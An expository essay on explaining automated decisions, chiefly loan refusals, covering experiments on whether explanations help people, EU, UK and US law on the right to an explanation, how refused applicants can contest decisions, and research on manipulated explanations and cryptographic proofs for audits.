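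People can also learn when to rely on a system if they find out afterwards whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants were told the correct answer after each case in only ten of them. Where people got explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Where people got both, the combination did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. None of the experiments compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

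If feedback is what makes explanations useful, they are hard to make useful in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Other proposals have less support. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people did better when they saw similar cases from the data, but sometimes did worse with the important features highlighted than with no explanation. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports research in which both examples and rules led people to accept wrong predictions without significantly improving their performance. It also describes a study in which explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was, which takes much less work.

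### Wrong explanations for correct advice

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that participants who got correct advice with an incorrect explanation picked up the faulty reasoning. They then did worse at the task, even after they stopped working with the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes similar harm in experiments with logic puzzles and bird photos. In the bird photo experiment, the harm was greatest for non-experts.

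A lender that checked only whether its staff made the right decisions could at first miss the harm done by a wrong explanation. Suppose the model correctly refused an applicant because of missed payments, but the explanation gave the applicant's short time at their address as the reason. A loan officer who followed the model would make the right decision, but might then start to count a short time at an address against other applicants, even when working without the model. Applicants who received the same explanation might put off moving house for no reason.

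### Court rulings and the intention to appeal

The people in these experiments mostly judged other people's cases. In a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults instead imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

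Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked and 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations seem to have had these effects mainly because people felt the court had treated them with respect, which accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

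Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had also found that explanations affect people's sense of fairness. Participants in the two experiments considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or when it gave people a hearing. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain the preference for human judges better than doubts about whether an AI could understand people's perspective. This doesn't contradict the Dublin study's emphasis on respect, because that study compared explanations with no explanation rather than humans with AI.

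A lower intention to appeal can be a good thing. Appeals cost money and can take months, so someone who understands that they have no case is better off not starting one. Courts can then spend more time on other appeals. Respect also matters for its own sake, even to someone whose appeal would fail.

People who learned only how the AI worked became almost as reluctant to appeal as those who learned about their own ruling. Like a model card, a general description might give people some reason to think that rulings are usually right, but it would reassure someone whose ruling was wrong just as much as everyone else.

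Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, and 100 of them have someone else's missed payment on their file. The invented figures below compare how many people would complain after three different letters.

| Letter | Complaints from the 100 with an error | Complaints from the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| General description of the model | 40 | 360 | 400 |
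| List of the missed payments that the lender counted | 80 | 270 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce the total number of complaints, and the lender might be pleased with either. The general description discourages ten people who would have been right to complain. The list leads 30 more such people to complain, because they can see the error, while more of the others realise that the lender's information is correct. A lender that judged its letters by the number of complaints could not tell whether they had informed people or merely calmed them down.

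The press release gives only average intentions to appeal and mentions no comparison of correct and mistaken rulings. Participants also only imagined the ruling, and people who could lose their home or custody of a child might react differently. To find out whether explanations discourage people with good grounds to appeal, researchers could put a visible mistake in some rulings and see whether participants who received them were more likely to appeal. A lender could do something similar with real cases by auditing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody complained about, and checking which letters had led people with errors on their files to complain.

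## What the law requires an explanation to contain

In the EU, people can demand an explanation when an automated system rejects them. The law was vague about what the explanation had to contain until 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

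The company challenged the order, arguing that the rest of the information was a trade secret. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score. It told her nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough.

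CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. CK had good reason to check, because the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know.

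### What the Court required

The Court ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. Legal scholars had disputed this for years, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires all AI decisions to be explainable, and predicted that the Court would have to settle what the GDPR requires.

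The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for them. The company therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach her result. The explanation had to be concise, easy to understand and easy to access, and had to show which of her data the company had used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the company used them.

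A company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A company also can't refuse to explain a calculation on the ground that it is too complex. CK had a separate right to see her data and check them for mistakes. If the company's real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her, it had to explain how it reached the real one.

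A company cannot use trade secrets to justify a blanket refusal. To protect a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see. The Court found an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. An authority that has both the formula and the company's explanation could also notice if they don't match, although the Court described its task as weighing interests, not checking accuracy.

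### How close this comes to a counterfactual explanation

The Court suggested that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to explain CK's credit score by telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that an income of £38,000 would have led to approval.

The suggestion is an option for national courts, which may accept other kinds of explanation or ask for more. The Court did not say who chooses the change or how many changes a company must mention. The lender could therefore mention the £38,000 and leave out the missed payment, even if the record of it was wrong. The Court also did not require the change to be possible, so a credit agency that used people's ages might tell someone that they would have got the contract if they had been ten years older.

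Even "how far" could mean either the smallest change that would reverse the decision (£8,000 of extra income for the applicant) or the effect of a given change (such as 0.05 points for an extra £1,000). The applicant can work out one from the other if the lender uses its simple formula and tells them their score and the threshold, but not if the lender uses a neural network whose output rises and falls unpredictably.

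### Who can ask, when and for what

CK's right to an explanation is linked to Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents.

In December 2023, the Court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. The Court rejected the argument that the agency only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. Under that argument, the agency could say it made no decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

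Two newer laws also cover decisions that people make with help from AI:

| Right | Who can ask | When | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | At any time, at reasonable intervals | Their data and, for solely automated decisions with significant effects, an explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to such a decision under the contract or consent exception | After the decision | Human intervention and a chance to give their view and contest the decision |
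| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision based on a high-risk system's output harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | After a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers whose credit assessment involved automated processing of their data | When a lender assesses them | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing, and a human review |

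The Consumer Credit Directive dates from 2023, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Its right to an explanation is easier to use than the GDPR's, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. If a loan officer made the final decision after reading the model's score, the applicant could still ask for an explanation.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover consumer credit. The European consumer organisation BEUC agrees, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. Article 86 matters more for someone like a job applicant whom a manager rejected partly because of a program's ranking. The manager's involvement could put the decision outside the GDPR right, and the credit directive does not cover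 hiring.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include technical documentation, logging, human oversight and telling people that an organisation is using such a system to make decisions about them.

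The delay does not affect Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the right.

People may still find the right hard to use before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that Article 86 therefore applies in practice only from the later date. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. Both readings are arguable, so a company has a possible defence if it refuses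 an explanation now. People may also find it hard to request an explanation from a company that doesn't yet have to tell them about its AI system.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements also won't apply to systems on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

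### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stating that a lender could not avoid this duty by arguing that its model was too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but the Act and the regulation still impose the duty.

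The American rules are closer to feature attribution than to counterfactuals. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For the invented applicant, these are income (−0.5) and missed payments (−0.3). The lender can instead compare the applicant with people who only just qualified. Suppose those people earn £32,000, have no missed payments and owe £20,000 on average, which gives a score of exactly 1.0. Income then contributes −0.1 and the missed payment −0.6, so the missed payment becomes the main reason. The commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American applicant may therefore get a list of reasons automatically, but not learn what would have changed the decision.

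Outside credit, the rules vary by place. New York City requires notice and bias audits for automated hiring tools, and a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions. In a 2016 case that Górski describes, Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of the risk-scoring program COMPAS in sentencing, even though its calculation was secret, because the sentence had a separate rationale.

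The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so people there can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions. UK courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban in Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions if the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The UK applicant therefore has similar ways to object to a refusal as an EU applicant, but less certainty about how much the lender must explain.

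### Enforcement

CK won a final judgment in Austria in 2019 but still had not received an adequate explanation when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The case then had to go back to Vienna, because the Court interprets the law but does not settle the dispute.

Some data protection authorities have acted faster. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for giving a customer only general information about its scoring method after its software refused him a credit card. He had a high income and a good external credit score. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals properly to customers with good credit. These cases suggest that regulators will punish an uninformative explanation, but they don't show how regulators would judge a detailed but misleading one.

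Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted explanations that gave only the general weights of a system's factors. Such explanations now look inadequate, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the person's own result as well as of how the system works.

Enforcement of Article 86 is less developed. People can complain to a national market surveillance authority about breaches of the AI Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several countries had still not appointed authorities after the amendments passed. Consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' guide for companies, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, notes that Article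 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked and, if they refuse to explain one, to give reasons within a short deadline.

### Three explanations for the loan applicant

Under the Court's wording, the letter must show which data the lender used and how, describe what the lender actually did, be concise and clear, and help the applicant contest the result. A counterfactual, an attribution table and a model card each meet only some of these requirements.

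The counterfactual "With an income of £38,000, you would have got the loan" is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't mention the missed payment or the debt, so the applicant would not know that the lender had used them. The Court allowed national judges to accept information about how different data would have changed the decision, but this sentence alone would probably leave out too much.

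The attribution table covers everything in the formula, with contributions of −0.5 for income, −0.3 for missed payments and +0.06 for debt. But without a sentence about the baseline, it might be no more intelligible than the formula. For a neural network, the lender would also need evidence that the numbers reflect the principles "actually applied".

A model card helps explain the procedure in general but contains nothing about this applicant's result, so it cannot satisfy the duty by itself.

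A short letter could do better by combining parts of all three:

> We scored your application on your income (£30,000), missed payments (one, according to your credit agency) and debt (£10,000). Income raises the score, while missed payments and debt lower it. You scored 0.6 and needed 1.0. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 1.2 and we would have approved the loan.

This letter seems to meet the Court's requirements, and it names the entry that the applicant most needs to check. Such a letter would be much harder to write for a model with hundreds of features, because one that named all the data would not be concise. The Court did not say which features a company could leave out.

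A supplier could help the lender by documenting how its explanation method works, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes. But where Article 86 applies, the organisation that uses the system has to give the affected person an explanation, even if another company built it.

### Legal criticism of technical explanations

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but consumers learn nothing they can use. Explanation methods mainly serve developers who want to improve a model. In earlier research, Górski and a colleague highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier, and people with legal training were unsure what to make of the highlighted passages.

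Górski proposes justification instead, meaning an argument that supports the decision using the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules. Judges are not expected to describe the neurons that fired while they decided a case, but they must justify their judgments, even when they rely on an expert. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same. The Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard for such arguments, since it requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A lender that reports that one missed payment took 0.6 off the score would then also have to say why the missed payment matters enough to refuse a loan.

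This is a gap in technical explanations, because a person can understand how a rule works without knowing whether it is reasonable. But a justification can sound plausible and have little to do with how the decision was made. If the model refused someone because of their postcode, the lender could still write a persuasive letter about their debt. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications with the help of logical rules, which would make such letters easy to produce, though he acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact. The Court's insistence on the principles "actually applied" is therefore an important safeguard, but checking which principles were applied still requires technical methods.

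*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) examines why the law requires people to give reasons and whether explanations from machines can serve the same purposes. It warns that unreliable explanations could be used to manipulate the people who receive them. That risk is greatest when the company writing the explanation would benefit if the recipient gave up.

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues compared the requirements of several areas of European and German law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They found that data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors require explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet any of these requirements, especially because they could not guarantee that an explanation was correct or indicate how confident the reader should be in it. A lender that buys explanation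 software therefore can't assume its output is legally sufficient, even if the supplier advertises it as compliant.

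## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A lender's letter explaining a refusal can be accurate, clear and lawful even when the refusal was wrong. For example, an applicant earning £30,000 might be refused a loan because their file includes someone else's missed payment. The explanation "if you earned £8,000 more, we would have approved your loan" is true of the model, but it doesn't reveal the error and makes the applicant seem far from qualifying. With a correct file, they would get the loan even if they earned only £26,000.

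In a May 2026 paper, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods do not give people enough evidence to have a wrong decision reversed, and they describe what evidence would be enough.

### What makes a decision correct

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it fits this aim, so that the lender approves people who would repay and refuses people who would default. Nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the lender must accept some risk of mistakes. It might, for example, lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule, given the applicant's true details:

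approve if P(repay | x) > τ

Here x stands for the true details and τ (tau) for the threshold of 0.8. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying may lose their job and default. The decision to lend to them would then be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

The lender doesn't know the true probability, and its file may contain mistakes. What it actually does is

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file. An epistemically incorrect decision can therefore come from a bad estimate, a bad file or both.

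Under these definitions, a decision is "correct" if it serves the lender's own aims, whether or not it is morally right. This standard is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant who can show that the lender has failed by its own standards has a good chance of persuading it. The table lists four claims that an applicant might try to prove, from strongest to weakest.

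| Claim | What it means for a refused applicant | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | They would have repaid | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemically contestable | Their true details justified a loan | Wrong entries on file, equally good models that give different decisions |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender decides wrongly about someone with similar details | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
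| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details | LIME |

Only the top two claims are reasons to reverse the decision. Almost every model is wrong about some people, so an error in a similar case is little evidence that this decision was wrong.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested that people could challenge decisions by comparing the explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data. A decision tree rejected one person's request for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. An explanation from LIME also indicated that asking for more money raised this person's chances. Both results conflict with the sensible rules of thumb that similar people should get the same decision and that a larger loan is harder to repay.

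Something is clearly wrong with this tree, but it may be the approval at 1,382 marks and not the refusal at 1,344. (Freiesleben and colleagues had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right in only 68% of cases, so a careful lender's model might behave less oddly.)

They prove the general point with a model that has one feature, which we can think of as a credit rating from 0 to 1. A person's true chance of repaying equals their rating, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the rating for ratings below 0.5, and 2 minus twice the rating for ratings of 0.5 or more. Someone with a rating of 0.24 gets an estimate of 0.48 and is refused, while someone with 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The first person can fairly object that two such similar people should get the same decision. But the lender's mistake was to approve the second person,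 whose true chance of repaying is only 26%.

The same model shows the limits of LIME. Around a rating of 0.6, LIME would correctly report that the model absurdly lowers its estimate when the rating improves. The estimate for this person is wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both numbers are above 0.5, so the decision to approve is right.

The Anchors method looks for a rule, called an anchor, that almost guarantees the model's decision in similar cases, such as "applicants with a missed payment and an income below £35,000 get a refusal". An applicant might reply that anyone with large savings should get a loan. If that rule of thumb is sound and the applicant has large savings, it is enough to show that the refusal was wrong, so the anchor isn't needed. If the applicant doesn't have large savings, the conflict between the two rules shows only that the lender wrongly refuses other people.

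All these arguments assume that common sense is right, but it is often wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, or to be wary of very high incomes, which sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

### Equally good models that give different decisions

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers a neural network starts from. Other choices could have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but gave a different decision about a particular person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

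Suppose the lender trained 100 networks in the same way, changing only such choices, and 70 refused the applicant while 30 approved. If refusal is correct, 30 networks are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. Either way, a network picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

P(wrong decision) ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

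The models can split because all their estimates are close to the threshold, which makes the applicant a borderline case. They can also split because their estimates are far apart, which suggests that the data contain little information about people like this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people about such splits. They add that the lender should pick the comparison models at random, without regard to the person's details, since otherwise it could choose models that happen to agree.

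They count a split as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, which seems too strong. The 30% is a property of the lender's method, not of the decision the applicant received. If refusal is correct, the applicant happened to get one of the 70 networks that are right. The split is a good reason for a person to reassess the case, and perhaps for the lender to give borderline applicants the benefit of the doubt, but it does not show that the applicant should have the loan. Agreement would not prove much either, because 100 networks trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

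### Wrong entries on the file

The argument is much simpler when the applicant's file contains an error. If the applicant can prove that an entry is false, and the lender's own model gives a different decision with the true value, the refusal was wrong by the lender's standards. The lender could dispute this only by arguing that its model is unreliable, but then it should not have relied on the model.

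Errors in an applicant's file are easy to miss. A credit history may list the same debt twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. Applicants normally know only what they wrote on the form, so they need to see the rest of the file to find these errors.

Applicants also need to know whether the error mattered. If the file says an applicant owes £10,000 but the debt is £5,000, correcting the file would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.75, and the lender would still refuse. Removing the missed payment would raise it to 1.2. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of changed inputs.

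### Facts that the model left out

A decision can also be wrong because the model leaves out an important fact. Suppose the missed payment is genuine, and 70% of people with the same income, missed payments and debt as the applicant repay their loans. If the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, it is right to refuse based on these facts. But suppose the applicant also has savings larger than the loan, and 90% of otherwise similar people with such savings repay. Once the lender takes the savings into account, it should approve the loan.

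Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They base it on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should use all the evidence they have. They also prove that if a lender's probability estimates were perfect, using extra information would not increase its mistakes on average and might reduce them.

Real lenders don't have perfect estimates, and a model with three features can't show how much savings should count. The applicant therefore has to persuade someone at the lender, much as a student accused of cheating might show a teacher their handwritten notes and early drafts. Applicants are also more likely to mention savings than an expensive divorce. The principle requires the lender to consider both, so it may reasonably ask more questions before changing its decision. Even then, the lender will make some mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, such as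 refusing an applicant who later wins the lottery and could have repaid the loan.

Lenders may object that all this would be expensive and could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision-maker can't afford to let people challenge its decisions, it may not be justified in automating them.

### Which failures a counterfactual can expose

Huang and Grote reach a somewhat more hopeful view of counterfactuals by asking how decisions go wrong.

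Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" may be enough to challenge a rejection. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues do not rule this out, because they set moral objections aside. A model trained on data from a discriminatory society may predict accurately and still treat people unjustly. This counterfactual also concerns the applicant's own case rather than an error in a similar one.

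A counterfactual used to challenge a decision need not describe the smallest change. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been of another race, the employer can't excuse this by showing that one more year of experience would also have got them one. A search for useful advice will usually miss such counterfactuals, since people can't change their race or age. Challenges and recourse mostly depend on different features, so one counterfactual can rarely serve both purposes.

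A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. A full check therefore has to change features together as well as one at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With three yes/no features that an employer must not use, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

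Counterfactuals can also help when a generally accurate model does not fit an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. This reasoning makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so it doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual reveals the pattern behind the prediction, but Yaojun needs considerable medical knowledge to see why the prediction is wrong in his case.

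Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in data or calculations. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Aisha can't get a mortgage because the bank has recorded her ratio of debt to income as higher than it is. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out her own and discover the mistake. If it mentions some other feature instead, she learns nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

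### Explanations as the start of a challenge

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from different standards for what an explanation should achieve. Huang and Grote ask only that it provide enough evidence to start a review, which they distinguish from enough evidence to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn the decision.

The lower standard suits explanations better. If an applicant could have got the loan by asking for 38 marks more, that does not show that the refusal was wrong, but a sensible bank would want an employee to look at the case. An explanation can also help people decide what to check, as a letter that mentions the missed payment does.

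An explanation can sometimes provide half of the proof that a decision was wrong. To reverse a loan refusal based on a missed payment, for example, an applicant must show that the missed payment was not theirs and that the lender would have approved the loan without it. A bank statement can establish the first point, and the counterfactual "without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan" establishes the second. The case for explanations is therefore fairly strong if the lender mentions the right feature, but the lender may prefer not to mention it.

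### When the explainer has something to lose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues base their argument on the difference between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model all want to find it, so they have good reason to choose the most revealing explanation. A lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, because the applicant might use the explanation to prove discrimination. An expert who regularly misleads people will eventually lose their trust, but this is less of a risk for a lender that sends a single letter to a stranger.

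The lender can choose a convenient explanation without lying. On German credit data, Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person when they used a common type of opaque model, and the lender could pick any of them. A lender with two equally accurate models could also keep the one with more convenient explanations, and an inspector would find nothing false in them. On a medical dataset, two models gave the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet the SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.

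"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" concludes that such explanations are at best trivial and at worst harmful in those contexts. This goes too far for counterfactuals about a particular entry in an applicant's record. If a lender admits that a missed payment decided the case, the applicant has learned something important, whatever the lender's motives. The argument does show that the lender should not be the only one to choose which counterfactual the applicant sees.

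### Models built to mislead

A dishonest company could go further and design the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made decisions about real people's data purely by race or gender, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP featured harmless factors instead. Both methods rely on a model's output for artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person, so a model can use harmless factors in those cases and still discriminate against real applicants.

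Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seemed to offer men and women, or other pairs of groups, equally easy ways to get a better result. But a tiny change to the data of people in the favoured group produced advice that was two to 20 times easier to follow. An auditor who compared explanations for the unchanged data would have concluded that the models were fair. The models lost no accuracy, so performance tests would not have raised suspicion.

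This worked against methods that improve a counterfactual step by step, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. Slightly randomising the starting point of the search, letting it change fewer features and using simpler models all made the explanations more reliable. Other work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), has tried to protect attribution methods. These experiments show that deception is possible, although they don't show that any lender has done it. They are still a good reason not to accept a company's explanations as evidence that its model is fair.

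### Outside audits and access for regulators

An outside examiner can check a company's explanations only by running its model. But Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out that an examiner who can run the model no longer needs the explanations. To look for sex discrimination, for example, the examiner could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in sex and count how often the decisions differ. Because the examiner chooses the test, the company can't choose one that makes its model look good.

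An examiner who also had the source code and training data could check that the explanation software works as claimed, and could retrain the model many times to see how often equally good versions give different decisions. But even full access would not reveal a single correct explanation, because none exists for a complicated model. It would also be hard to prove that a company had chosen its data or settings for a bad reason. And examining a system built by a large team takes more staff and money than most examiners have.

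Audits can also mislead if the company knows the test in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine published schemes for certifying secret models were at least partly vulnerable to this. They recommend that auditors use data the company has not seen.

Testing a model directly is clearly a better way to find faults that affect many people than collecting explanations. But like any inspection of a model, it can't reveal a mistake in one applicant's file.

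### Cryptographic proof of an explanation

A company that keeps its model secret could use one model for decisions and a more respectable one for explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system that prevents such a swap without revealing the model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without disclosing the secret information behind it. For a bank, it would work like this:

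1. Before it handles any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The bank can't later find different weights that match the same string.
2. When an applicant asks for an explanation, the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number. Together, these determine the altered copies of the application that LIME will use, so the bank can't pick convenient ones.
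3. The bank sends the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated both with the committed model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

In tests on three datasets, two of them about credit, the bank took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so a larger model would need much more computing. The bank must prove what the model does with each of LIME's 300 altered copies of the application. A proof for a counterfactual should need less computing, since it involves only the original application and the changed one.

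*NanoZK* (2026) describes a related method for proving that a language model's output came from a particular committed model. Such proofs could stop a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but they do not cover explanations, so an applicant would still not know why the model gave that output.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their proof can't detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. The bank would commit to the deceptive model, run LIME honestly and pass every check. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, showing that a model came from a committed dataset and a stated training method. That would rule out secret changes to the training method, but the bank could still have chosen misleading data.

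The proof also doesn't establish that the applicant's file is accurate. If the file includes someone else's missed payment, the bank can still prove that it used the right model, calculated the score of 0.6 correctly and ran LIME as promised. To show that the refusal was wrong, the applicant needs to see the file and find a bank statement that contradicts it.
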